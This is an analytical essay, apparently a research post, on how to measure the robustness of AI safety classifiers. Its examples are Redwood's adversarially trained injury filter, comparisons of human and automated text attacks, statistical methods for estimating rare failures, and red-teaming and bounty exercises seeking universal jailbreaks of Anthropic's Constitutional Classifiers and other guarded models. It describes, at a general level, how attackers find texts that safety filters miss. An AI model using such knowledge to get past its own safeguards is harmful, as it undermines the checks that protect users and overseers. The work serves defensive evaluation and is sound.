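Researchers using the same tool found much more explicit failures. In an example from the first version of the paper, one researcher spent about an hour producing a text in which a character's heart explodes and he dies instantly. After publication, Nate Thomas's colleagues credited "Nate" with a similar text in which the character's eyes explode. Ziegler reported that this text took around 40 minutes to produce and that the classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, below the threshold of just under 0.2%.

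These times are weak evidence about how long a severe failure takes to find. The two texts have almost the same opening, about a man enjoying "the light and flowers with his love", and in both the dying character then lists security measures. The second was probably a variation on the first, so the 40 minutes recorded for it may not include the time needed to come up with the idea. We also don't know how often researchers searched for an hour and found nothing.

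The contractors' instructions may explain much of the difference in severity. Redwood asked them to get the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious. Ziegler wrote that this naturally led contractors towards the edge of the definition of "injurious". A vague description of a death that scored 0.001 met the request better than an explicit one that scored 0.0017.

Redwood's feedback reinforced this. The team showed contractors the labels for some of their texts and tracked the share that labellers marked "yes". That share rose from 40% to 70% while the team collected the tool-assisted training texts, as "unsure" fell from 30% to 20% and "no" from 30% to 10%. Contractors learned from the feedback to write texts that labellers would mark "yes", but it gave them no reason to make those texts clearer cases than they needed to be.

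Researchers also knew more about the classifier and had a different goal, so the comparison can't separate the effect of skill from that of instructions. An experimenter could separate them by randomly assigning half of the contractors to minimise the score and the other half to make the injury as severe as possible while staying under the threshold. If the second group found explicit deaths as often as the researchers did, the original instructions would have been the main obstacle.

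### Does doubling the search time matter?

Adversarial training doubled the time red-teamers needed to find a failure with the tool, from 13 minutes to 26. Oliver Habryka, commenting on Redwood's announcement, thought this was too small to be a substantial increase in robustness. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, which would make it impossible for an unassisted person to find a failure and very difficult even for someone with tools for inspecting the model. He wrote that several doublings might add up to real safety, but that the first was probably much easier to achieve than the later ones would be.

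A rough calculation supports his point about the labor required. Twelve more doublings would raise the time per find from 26 minutes to about 1,775 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Suppose each doubling required another 4,904 texts, the number in Redwood's last round, and each text took as long to find as it did at the start of that doubling. The first doubling would take about 2,100 hours of searching, and the twelfth would take more than four million. Redwood would need better tools, less laborious ways to get examples, or a model that learned more from each example.

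Ziegler replied that the team had made real progress, although he too had hoped for more. He considered the classifier quite robust compared with ordinary machine-learning models, most of which people can easily break. He guessed that finding a clear failure without the tool would take at least several hours, but nobody had tried it on the final classifier. He also thought the project had improved attack more than defence. The 4,900 tool-assisted texts were few for a model with 304 million parameters, and he expected larger models to learn more from the same number.

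Habryka was judging how much adversarial training helped. Ziegler was partly judging how many hours it would take to find a clear failure, and could be right about that even if the training had contributed nothing, because the low threshold already made the baseline classifier hard to fool.

### Learning about injuries or learning about the attack

In his follow-up post, Ziegler was more doubtful about the doubling itself. He suspected that much of it came from the classifier learning to recognise "telltale signs" of the texts that Redwood's attacks produced. A classifier that had learned to flag the odd prose that the menu produced would resist more attacks of that kind without getting better at recognising injuries in other texts.

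Several results fit this explanation. The team tested the final classifier with the same tool that had produced much of its adversarial training data. Training did not measurably reduce failures on randomly sampled text, and severe failures remained. Ziegler also reported that the classifier scored more than 99% of the tool-assisted texts in a validation set below 0.5, although labellers had found injuries in about two-thirds of that set. With a threshold near 0.002, raising a text's score from 0.001 to 0.003 was enough to block it, and a tendency to score strange prose slightly higher would be enough to do that. Ziegler attributed the low scores to the model being too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

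Other results fit this explanation less well. The final classifier was also about 2.2 times as hard to break without the tool, and texts written without the menu should have less of its odd prose. But the training data included texts that people had written by hand, so the classifier could have learned signs of those too, and the interval for this gain is wide. Ziegler and colleagues found that the final classifier rejected 24.5% of ordinary harmless texts, compared with 25.5% for the baseline, so it had not simply become more likely to reject any text.

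An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the style of a text and its content independently. One set of texts would be harmless stories that people had edited with the menu until they had the same odd style as the attacks. The other would be injurious stories in plain prose, written by people who had never seen the tool or a classifier's score. The team would run both sets through the baseline and the retrained classifier:

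| Texts | If training taught the classifier about injuries | If training taught it the attack's style |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in the attack's style | Both classifiers reject a similar share | The retrained classifier rejects more |
| Injurious, in plain prose | The retrained classifier rejects more | Both classifiers reject a similar share |

The menu for the harmless set should rank words using a third classifier. If it used the baseline's scores, the edits would favour texts that the baseline accepts, and the retrained classifier would seem more prone to flag harmless texts by comparison. The plain injurious texts would have to be subtle enough for the baseline to miss some of them, or neither classifier would have room to improve. If the results supported both explanations, the sizes of the two changes would show which effect was larger.

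The team could also measure how long new searchers take to find failures with a method that wasn't used in training. A robustness gain that stayed near 2 would suggest that the classifier had learned something general, while a drop towards 1 would support Ziegler's suspicion.

Contractors' habits may have contributed to the problem. Ziegler wrote that many of them kept reusing simple tactics they had found, while the team updated the classifier only once when collecting tool-assisted training texts. After that update, the time per text rose from 13 minutes to 22. He proposed retraining after many small batches, so that each tactic would soon stop working and contractors would have to find another. After enough rounds, only texts that looked like ordinary stories would get past the classifier, and it would have to learn to recognize the injuries themselves.

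### People compared with programs

The best search method can also change with the measure. In Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, 43 crowdworkers and four programs attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They could replace individual words but not add or delete any, and were supposed to preserve the review's meaning. The workers saw the classifier's response after each change and highlighting on the words that affected it most. Other people then judged whether each altered review still expressed its original opinion:

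| Searcher | Reviews that fooled the classifier | Share of those that kept their original sentiment | Average queries per valid success | Altered reviews with added grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 92.4% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 56.5% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

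People used the fewest queries (submissions of a text to the classifier), but ranked second on grammar, third on success rate and last on preserving the sentiment. TextFooler preserved the sentiment best. SememePSO had the highest success rate and introduced the fewest new grammatical errors, but it needed about 13,000 times as many queries as people did.

Mozes and colleagues concluded that people were much more efficient than the programs, but the size of that advantage depends on which attempts are counted. In the published averages, which cover only valid successes, people used about one forty-seventh as many queries as TextFooler. Roughly half of people's attempts failed, however, and many of the others were invalid because they changed the review's opinion. If the failed and invalid attempts took about as many queries as the valid ones, people needed around 50 queries for each valid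 success and TextFooler needed around 570, only about 11 times as many.

The published count also leaves out the queries used for highlighting. The web page calculates how much each word matters by removing it from the review and checking the classifier's score again. For a 200-word review, this takes about 200 extra queries, even if the page does it only once. Counting them would remove most of people's advantage over BAE and TextFooler.

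People would probably do worse than the programs if measured by time. They spent an average of 111 minutes on four reviews, or roughly 100 minutes per valid success. This overstates the time they needed, because they had to make at least 15 changes to each review and some may have taken breaks. But a program that could run 100 queries a second would finish TextFooler's 515 queries in about five seconds.

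Mozes and colleagues cautioned that comparing the success rates could be misleading, because people can't be expected to make thousands of attempts on one review. They suggested limiting the programs to the number of attempts people make. That would be a sensible test for a classifier that blocks users after 20 attempts. For a classifier that attackers can download and query freely, a limit on time or money would be more realistic.

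In this study, researchers with experience in language processing fooled the classifier even less often than the crowdworkers did, whereas Redwood's researchers found more severe failures than its contractors did. The tasks were very different, but the contrast is a reason to test whether experts are the stronger attackers rather than assume it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested defences for language models with both human and automated attacks, describes similar difficulties. Automated attacks often make orders of magnitude more attempts than humans, so they may look worse on success per attempt even if they find more breaks or find them sooner. Human attackers in open competitions also range from beginners to experts, and some submit the same attack repeatedly. Suppose that 95 of 100 entrants succeed on 1% of their attempts, the other five succeed on 50%, and everyone makes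 the same number of attempts. The average success rate is about 3.5%, so a program that succeeds on 10% of its attempts looks nearly three times as good as the human entrants. But the best five succeed five times as often as the program, and an operator facing skilled attackers should compare the program with them.

The mix of tasks also affects the ranking. Mulla and colleagues compared automated and manual success rates for each challenge on the Crucible platform. Automated attacks had the higher rate on most challenges, especially those that required systematic exploration or pattern matching, but manual attacks sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning. If more challenges had required creative reasoning, the overall advantage of automation would probably have been smaller, even with the same attackers and programs.

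## Estimating a failure rate when failures are rare

Besides search times, an operator needs to know how often a filter will fail on ordinary text. If the filter is good, the operator has to estimate a very low failure rate from a handful of failures.

### One classifier, several failure rates

Ziegler and colleagues tested their classifiers on 100,033 texts, each a randomly chosen story opening with one continuation from the generator. Labellers found injuries in 2,447 of them. The baseline classifier wrongly accepted two of these and rejected 25.5% of the harmless texts, so it accepted about 72,700 texts in total. Its failure rate depends on the denominator:

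| Denominator | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious texts in the sample | 2 in 2,447 | 0.08% |
| All texts in the sample | 2 in 100,033 | 2.0 in 100,000 |
| Texts in the sample that the classifier accepted | 2 in about 72,700 | 2.8 in 100,000 |
| Outputs of the generator with the filter running | Weighted estimate | 3.0 in 100,000 |
| Validated attacks on this classifier | All of them | 100% |

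The 0.08% miss rate measures how well the classifier recognises injuries. The rate of 3.0 in 100,000 measures how often a reader of the filtered stories would come across one. This second rate is much lower mainly because only 2.4% of the generator's continuations contained an injury. If a quarter of them had, and the classifier had made errors at the same rates, about 37 in 100,000 accepted texts would have contained an injury.

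### Weighting the story openings

The filtered generator draws continuations of an opening until the classifier accepts one, and stops after 100 draws if none is accepted. As Ziegler explained to Filan, an opening that often leads to injuries takes many draws, and the classifier can make a mistake on each one. The test set contains only one continuation per opening, so a simple count of failures among the accepted texts underweights these openings.

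Suppose half of all openings are quiet scenes and half are battles. The classifier accepts 90 out of 100 continuations of quiet scenes, none of which contain an injury. It accepts ten out of 100 continuations of battles, one of which contains an injury. A tenth of the filtered battle scenes will therefore contain an injury. Battles make up half of the openings, so the failure rate across all filtered outputs is 5%. A simple count gives 1% instead, because only one of the 100 accepted texts contains an injury.

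To correct for this, Ziegler and colleagues generated 100 new continuations of an opening and measured the share that the classifier accepted. The opening's weight is 1 divided by that share, and

failure rate = total weight of accepted injurious texts / total weight of all accepted texts

In the example, each battle text has a weight of 10 and each quiet text a weight of 1.11. The injurious text contributes 10 out of a total of 200, which gives the correct 5%. The formula in the paper's appendix omits the restriction to accepted texts, but without that restriction, injuries that the classifier had caught would count as failures. This method let the team test all four classifiers on one labelled dataset. Labelling each classifier's filtered outputs separately would have required four times as many labels.

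The published 95% interval for the baseline runs from 0 to 7.0 in 100,000. Ziegler and colleagues calculated it by resampling the openings, and they think it is too narrow. Resampling can reuse only the misses already in the data, and the weights ranged from 1 to 100. The weights of all the accepted texts should add up to about 100,000, one for each opening, so the baseline's two misses must have had a combined weight of about 3. A single miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about 103 in 100,000. Even if a larger sample would contain a few such misses, this one could easily have contained none.

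The lower limit of zero is also wrong if the labels are correct, because the classifier missed two injuries. Even without weights, an exact calculation for two failures in 72,700 accepted texts gives an interval of 0.3 to 9.9 per 100,000.

### What two misses can show

The binomial distribution gives an exact interval for a miss rate. Suppose a classifier misses two of 2,447 injurious texts. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the rate at which a sample of that size would have a 2.5% chance of producing two or fewer misses, and the lower limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of producing two or more. The interval is about 0.01% to 0.30% for two misses and about 0.03% to 0.36% for three. The usual plus-or-minus formula would put the lower limit for two misses below zero.

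The classifier trained on the manual attacks missed three injuries, and the other three classifiers missed two each. The confidence intervals for their failure rates overlap almost completely, so these counts can't show which classifier is best. All four were tested on the same texts, so the baseline and the final classifier can be compared more directly. They missed one text in common, and each missed one that the other caught, so this comparison shows no difference between them either.

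If a test of n texts finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. A team that labels 3,000 texts and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that it is below 1 in a million would take three million texts without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure turned up.

Comparing two small rates takes even more. The estimated failure rates of the filtered generator were 3.0 in 100,000 with the baseline classifier and 2.2 in 100,000 with the final one. To detect a difference of this size with 80% power, a team would need this many texts for each classifier:

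n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.000030 and p₂ = 0.000022, this is about 6.4 million labelled outputs per classifier, 64 times the size of Redwood's test set. Redwood's estimate for random sampling implies a price of about 33 cents a text, so the labels would cost roughly $2.1 million per classifier.

A team that runs both classifiers on the same texts can save money by labelling only the texts on which the classifiers disagree, because a text that both accept or both reject doesn't affect the difference between their numbers of misses. But these labels would not give the failure rate of either classifier.

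### Four disputed texts

Larger samples don't help if the labels are wrong. The four classifiers had nine misses between them, but these came from only four texts, which the researchers reviewed:

| Text | Missed by | Researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker says she won't die forgotten, then adds, "Not like Alex." | All but the final classifier | Clearly injurious, because it reveals a death |
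| Logan "didn't look so good" when a friend last saw him | Final classifier only | Probably injured or ill, but he could have been drunk |
| Someone will have to stay for a few nights with a person whose cut arm needs stitches | Classifier trained on manual attacks only | Arguably reveals a worse injury, but has other readings |
| A character is told to remember a past life | All four | Technically injurious, because it implies an earlier death |

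If only the clear case counts, the baseline missed one injury and the final classifier missed none. A difference of one text is far too little evidence of an improvement, but this slightly stricter definition would have made the tie look like a success for adversarial training.

When failures are this rare, even very accurate labellers can produce more false alarms than there are real failures. Suppose 3 in 100,000 accepted texts are injurious, and labellers wrongly see an injury in 1 of every 10,000 harmless texts. The measured failure rate would be about 13 in 100,000, more than four times the true rate. Missing real injuries has a smaller effect. If labellers missed a tenth of them, that alone would lower the measured rate only from 3 to 2.7 in 100,000. They may miss a larger share of the injuries that got past the classifier, though, since those are probably harder to notice.

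A team can have experts review every apparent miss with little work, as Redwood's researchers did. But this can only lower the estimated failure rate, because it never finds a miss that the labellers overlooked. A fairer review would also include some of the accepted texts that labellers had called harmless. The 391 texts on which Redwood's first two labellers disagreed would have been a good place to start.

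Ziegler told Filan that he wished the team had used a narrow definition of catastrophe for testing and a wider one for training. The classifier would then have learned to reject borderline texts as a safety margin, but missing one wouldn't have counted as a catastrophe.

### What the low threshold cost

The baseline missed so few injuries partly because its threshold was only 0.0017. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the lowest threshold that would have little effect on story quality. They asked people to compare pairs of unfiltered continuations, using 4 to 100 pairs for each opening. They could then simulate the filter at any threshold by considering only the continuations it would accept, without collecting new ratings.

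For each classifier, they measured how often people preferred the filtered continuation, counting ties as half. They then chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% interval for that rate stayed above 48%. If the filter accepted nothing for an opening, that opening counted as a loss for the filter. New comparisons on 5,000 openings then confirmed that the drop in quality was small.

In the test sample, the filter rejected a quarter of the harmless texts, or roughly ten for every injury that the baseline caught. In use, it rejected a larger share of the continuations it saw, 50% to 60%, because the generator makes more attempts at openings that lead to rejections.

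Ziegler told Filan that output quality measured the filter's downside better than false positives alone, because it was closer to the system's purpose. It was also an easy standard to meet, since a story can continue in many equally good ways. He expected such a cautious filter to do more damage on tasks with fewer good answers. The quality measure also covered only one sentence at a time, and he thought a long story written under the filter would probably become boring.

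Classifiers must be compared at the same false positive rate, because any of them can miss fewer injuries by rejecting more text. Suppose that classifier A misses two injuries while rejecting 25% of harmless texts, and classifier B misses 12 while rejecting 5%. If B would miss only one injury when its threshold was lowered until it also rejected 25%, B is the better choice for an operator who can tolerate that many false positives. The team should set the thresholds on separate data, so that chance features of the test set don't influence them.

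Redwood matched its classifiers on output quality, which left some differences in false positives. The classifier trained on manual and paraphrased attacks rejected 27.8% of harmless texts, while the final one rejected 24.5%. Ziegler and colleagues also plotted misses against false positives at 20 thresholds from 0.0001 to 0.1. Higher thresholds produce more misses, which gives more data for comparing classifiers. The adversarially trained classifiers did not perform noticeably worse at these higher thresholds, but a classifier that does better at 0.1 won't necessarily do better at 0.002.

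### Miss rates on adversarial texts

A classifier's miss rate on adversarial texts depends on which classifier the attackers were trying to fool. Contractors could submit only texts that the target classifier accepted, so its miss rate on the validated attacks is 100%, no matter how long each attack took to find.

Testing each classifier on the attacks written against the others is more informative. For the baseline and the final classifier, the results were roughly these:

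| Attacks written against | Missed by the baseline | Missed by the final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline | 100% by construction | A minority |
| The final classifier | Nearly as many as the final classifier missed | 100% by construction |

Retraining had fixed many of the baseline's weaknesses, and most of the remaining ones were old. If it had only replaced old weaknesses with new ones, the baseline would have caught many of the attacks on the final classifier. If it had changed little, the final classifier would have missed most of the attacks on the baseline.

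Some of the final classifier's advantage on attacks written against the baseline may arise because attackers stop editing a text once it scores just below the target's threshold. A slightly different classifier may score the same text just above its own threshold and catch it. Even a second baseline, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, would probably catch some attacks on the original. Redwood had trained 25 versions of each classifier with different settings and random seeds, so it could have used a spare baseline to measure this effect. The effect would not explain why attacks on the final classifier worked so well on the baseline.

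Pooling all the attacks into one test set would make the results harder to interpret. Suppose contractors spend equal time attacking two classifiers and find 200 failures in the original and 100 in the retrained one. If each classifier misses half of the attacks found against the other, the original misses 250 of the 300 attacks (83%) and the retrained one misses 200 (67%). These rates depend on how many of the attacks were found against each classifier, so they would change if contractors divided their time differently.

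None of these percentages is a failure rate for deployment, because nobody knows how often the generator would write such texts. To calculate a failure rate from known failures, a tester needs the probability that each would have occurred without an attacker.

### Estimating rare failures from fewer samples

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that future work could use techniques like adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a very small probability into a product of larger ones. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu trace this method to statistical physics and particle simulation, and note that Stefan Webb and colleagues applied it to image classifiers in 2019.

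The tester might start with 1,000 random inputs and a program that scores how close each one is to causing a failure. They keep the best 100, copy them to get back to 1,000, and randomly alter the copies. The altered copies must still score at least as high as the worst of the 100, and must otherwise look like ordinary inputs that score that high. If a tenth of the inputs survive each round and the fifth cutoff is the score at which failures begin, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. In the ideal case, where the altered copies are independent, the standard error is about 21% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million inputs to get the same standard error.

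This requires a way to make small random changes, which is harder with words than with pixels, and a program that can score near-failures. For a text to count as a failure of the injury filter, it must be injurious and the classifier must accept it. The classifier's score measures only the second condition.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in a small test. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that is refused on every try in a small test may still have a p of 1 in 10,000. For the story filter, the query would be an opening, and p would be the chance that its filtered continuation contained an injury.

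Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries. Suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third between these two points, and under the formula it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 100,000 queries should then have a p of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, the forecast would have been 0.3%. Small differences among the top few queries can therefore change the forecast several-fold.

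They tested the method on attempts to get Claude models to reveal how to make dangerous substances, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful answer as a stand-in for all harmful answers. Their forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. They simulated deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the tests.

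The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model, so their forecasts don't cover the kind of search that Redwood's contractors carried out.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling makes failures more common on purpose, then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a language model by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

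estimated rate = average of h × (probability under the original / probability under the unsafe version)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. If 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those was 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original model, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones, which would give an estimate of 0. A single harmful answer would give an estimate of 1 in 500, 20 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also describes how plain sampling tends to produce large errors in either direction, and uses importance sampling to avoid them.

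Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling using a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. The unsafe version of the model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can, or the estimate will be too low. The tester must also calculate each answer's probability under both models, which outsiders testing a commercial system usually can't do. A program has to classify the answers as harmful or harmless, so its mistakes affect the estimate.

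They also found that rewording a query, even without trying to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one query may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from a slightly different query.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts splitting to text generation, which avoids the need for a second model. The program writes many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies some of the answers that seem more likely to fail and drops some of the others, adjusting their weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

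For example, suppose 100 unfinished stories start with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them seem to be heading for violence. The program can replace those two with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0004, and reduce the other 98 to 50, each with a weight of 0.0196. If five of the 50 copies end in failure and none of the other stories do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program sorts the stories. But sorting them badly makes individual estimates unreliable, and a run may find no failures at all. They sort by the model's internal activations, so the tester needs access to those. The method works on one fixed prompt at a time and needs an automatic score for the finished text. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) combines importance sampling with repeated edits to a finished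 text, and demonstrates the editing on a readability score that a program can calculate.

To check methods of this kind, researchers need to know the true rate. Parulekar and Liu used very small language models on which earlier researchers had run about 4.3 billion random inputs. The methods had to estimate how often a model would choose a particular next word, with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that led to that word often found none and estimated the rate as zero. A method that recombined the model's internal activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the rate.

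Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the activations, was less biased, but its estimates varied more from word to word. It was the better method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but not when underestimates counted much more heavily. They caution that its estimates are not safety guarantees, partly because the activations it finds may not correspond to any real text.

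### Using fewer human labels

These methods rely on automatic scoring because they examine so many outputs. For the injury filter, a team could use a larger, slower language model as the judge and have people check the failures it flags. The estimate would still leave out injuries that both the judge and the classifier missed.

A simpler form of weighted sampling needs only human labels. If most misses have scores just below the threshold, the team can label a larger share of the texts there. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of the accepted texts contains four-fifths of the misses. The team could label all of that tenth and a random sixth of the rest, counting each miss from the rest six times. This plan would need half as many labels as plain sampling for the same precision. If the misses were spread evenly over all scores, it would need more labels than plain sampling.

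## Interpreting large red-teaming exercises on deployed classifiers

AI companies have paid hundreds of people to try to break the classifiers that guard their language models. These exercises can take thousands of hours and produce very few breaks, so the companies often have to interpret a count of one or zero.

### The prototype and its 3,000 hours

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran one such exercise on prototype classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes these classifiers, which read users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team trained them on examples that language models wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content.

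The red-teamers were trying to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a guarded model to answer most or all of a set of forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because a non-expert would need many detailed, reliable answers to carry out a complicated process.

The researchers recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. They invited 405 people and counted 183 as active, meaning those people had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Over two months, participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. The researchers told them how the defence worked and, for most of the programme, let them revise each report once after learning which answers had passed. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered, and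 the programme paid out $95,000 in total.

A language model graded each answer against a checklist of key facts taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, though nine had more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had more than five passing answers.

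The team estimated participants' hours from usage logs rather than timing them. They divided the logs into intervals and counted a person as working throughout any interval in which they sent a query. They chose the interval length so that the estimates matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000 hours" is a cautious summary. Sharma and colleagues warn that people may have overstated their hours.

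The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which made it impractical to deploy. The team then built a version with smaller classifiers and recalibrated thresholds. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, but it covered only chemical weapons, and in the paper the team tested it only with automated attacks. Those attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming therefore tested the prototype, not the later version with the 0.38-point increase in refusals. When the team applied the improved method to the original, broader constitution, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

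### The public test

In February 2025, Anthropic put the later version online for a week for people to attack, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. The page's chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count may leave out anyone who didn't pass it.

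Four people passed all eight levels, all on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, while the other two had not met its criteria. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The counts don't establish that the prototype was harder to break, although it refused far more traffic. If both versions yielded universal jailbreaks at the same hourly rate, a single jailbreak found across the two exercises would have a 55% chance of coming from the public test, assuming the prototype faced 3,000 hours of search, or 44% assuming it faced 4,720. The public test also gave participants immediate grading, which would have made searching easier.

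### Four systems and 21 vulnerabilities

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems, again using paid red-teamers. The "last-generation" system has one classifier for requests and another for answers. The exchange classifier evaluates each answer together with the request. In the two-stage system, a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The production system's first stage is a probe, a simple calculation that uses the guarded model's internal activations and takes almost no compute.

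The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Queries from red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to last generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
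| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The production system had the lowest rate, but red-teamers found only one vulnerability in it, so the 95% interval is about 0.1 to 28 per million queries, which includes the rates of all the other systems. If it were as easy to break per query as the last-generation system, there would still be a 15% chance of finding no more than one of the two systems' 14 vulnerabilities in it. In the same comparison with the two-stage system, the chance is about 50%. The evidence that the production system is more robust is far weaker than the evidence that it is much cheaper to run.

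The exercises also differed. For the two-stage and production systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, gave red-teamers sample questions with grading checklists, and replaced four of the eight questions. These changes may have made breaks easier to find. But Anthropic also reduced the reward for attacks that answered fewer questions, so red-teamers had less reason to report one that worked on only six of the eight.

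A rate per query also depends on how attackers work. The production system's attackers sent 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or one every 32 seconds. If scripts sent many of those queries, the rate per query would look low even if the system was easy to break. Cunningham and colleagues don't give total hours for the other three systems, so readers can't compare the four systems by rate per hour instead.

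The paper reports no universal jailbreak because no attack on the production system answered all eight questions with half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. But it also defines a universal jailbreak as a method that works on a majority of the questions in a domain. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it could qualify under that definition.

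The size of the reported drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the earlier figure of 0.38%. The drop is about a third if the baseline is the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own last-generation system.

### A 40-fold difference in expert effort

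The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts took 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long.

AISI describes one test of each system, both using requests about biological misuse. It refers to "an expert red-teamer" but doesn't name the systems or say how many people worked on each test, whether the same person did both, or how many attempts and requests there were. If the chance of success were constant, one search time per system would give a 95% interval for the ratio of their average search times that runs from roughly 1 to 1,600.

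The 10 minutes also exclude most of the work behind the first attack, because the expert used a method that was already public, while the second system required a new one. If that new method became public, the next expert might break the second system in minutes, even with the same classifiers. The 40-fold difference therefore reflects both the strength of the safeguards and what attackers already knew.

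In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, Xander Davies called attack time a "pretty rough metric". He also said that one model took about five hours to break on the biological requests its safeguards specifically covered, but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different companies, he said, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. A tester could therefore find a thirtyfold difference within one model, or a tenfold difference between two current models, without any change over time.

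AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much effort companies put into safeguards and which requests they choose to defend against. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI has also found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the time human experts need no longer reliably indicates how hard those systems are to break.

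### What a search that finds nothing supports

Red-teamers spent at least 3,000 hours on Anthropic's prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. If they find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one per 1,000 hours, with 95% confidence. Using the mean estimate of 4,720 hours instead, the limit is about one per 1,570 hours. Both limits apply only to that prototype, the ten questions used in the exercise, and red-teamers similar to those who took part.

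Upper limits on the rate of breaks also depend on what counts as a break. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues excluded it because the classifier had flagged the answer and a bug had then let a little more of it through. An attacker wouldn't care which component had failed, and counting this report as a break of the whole system would raise the limit to about one per 630 hours.

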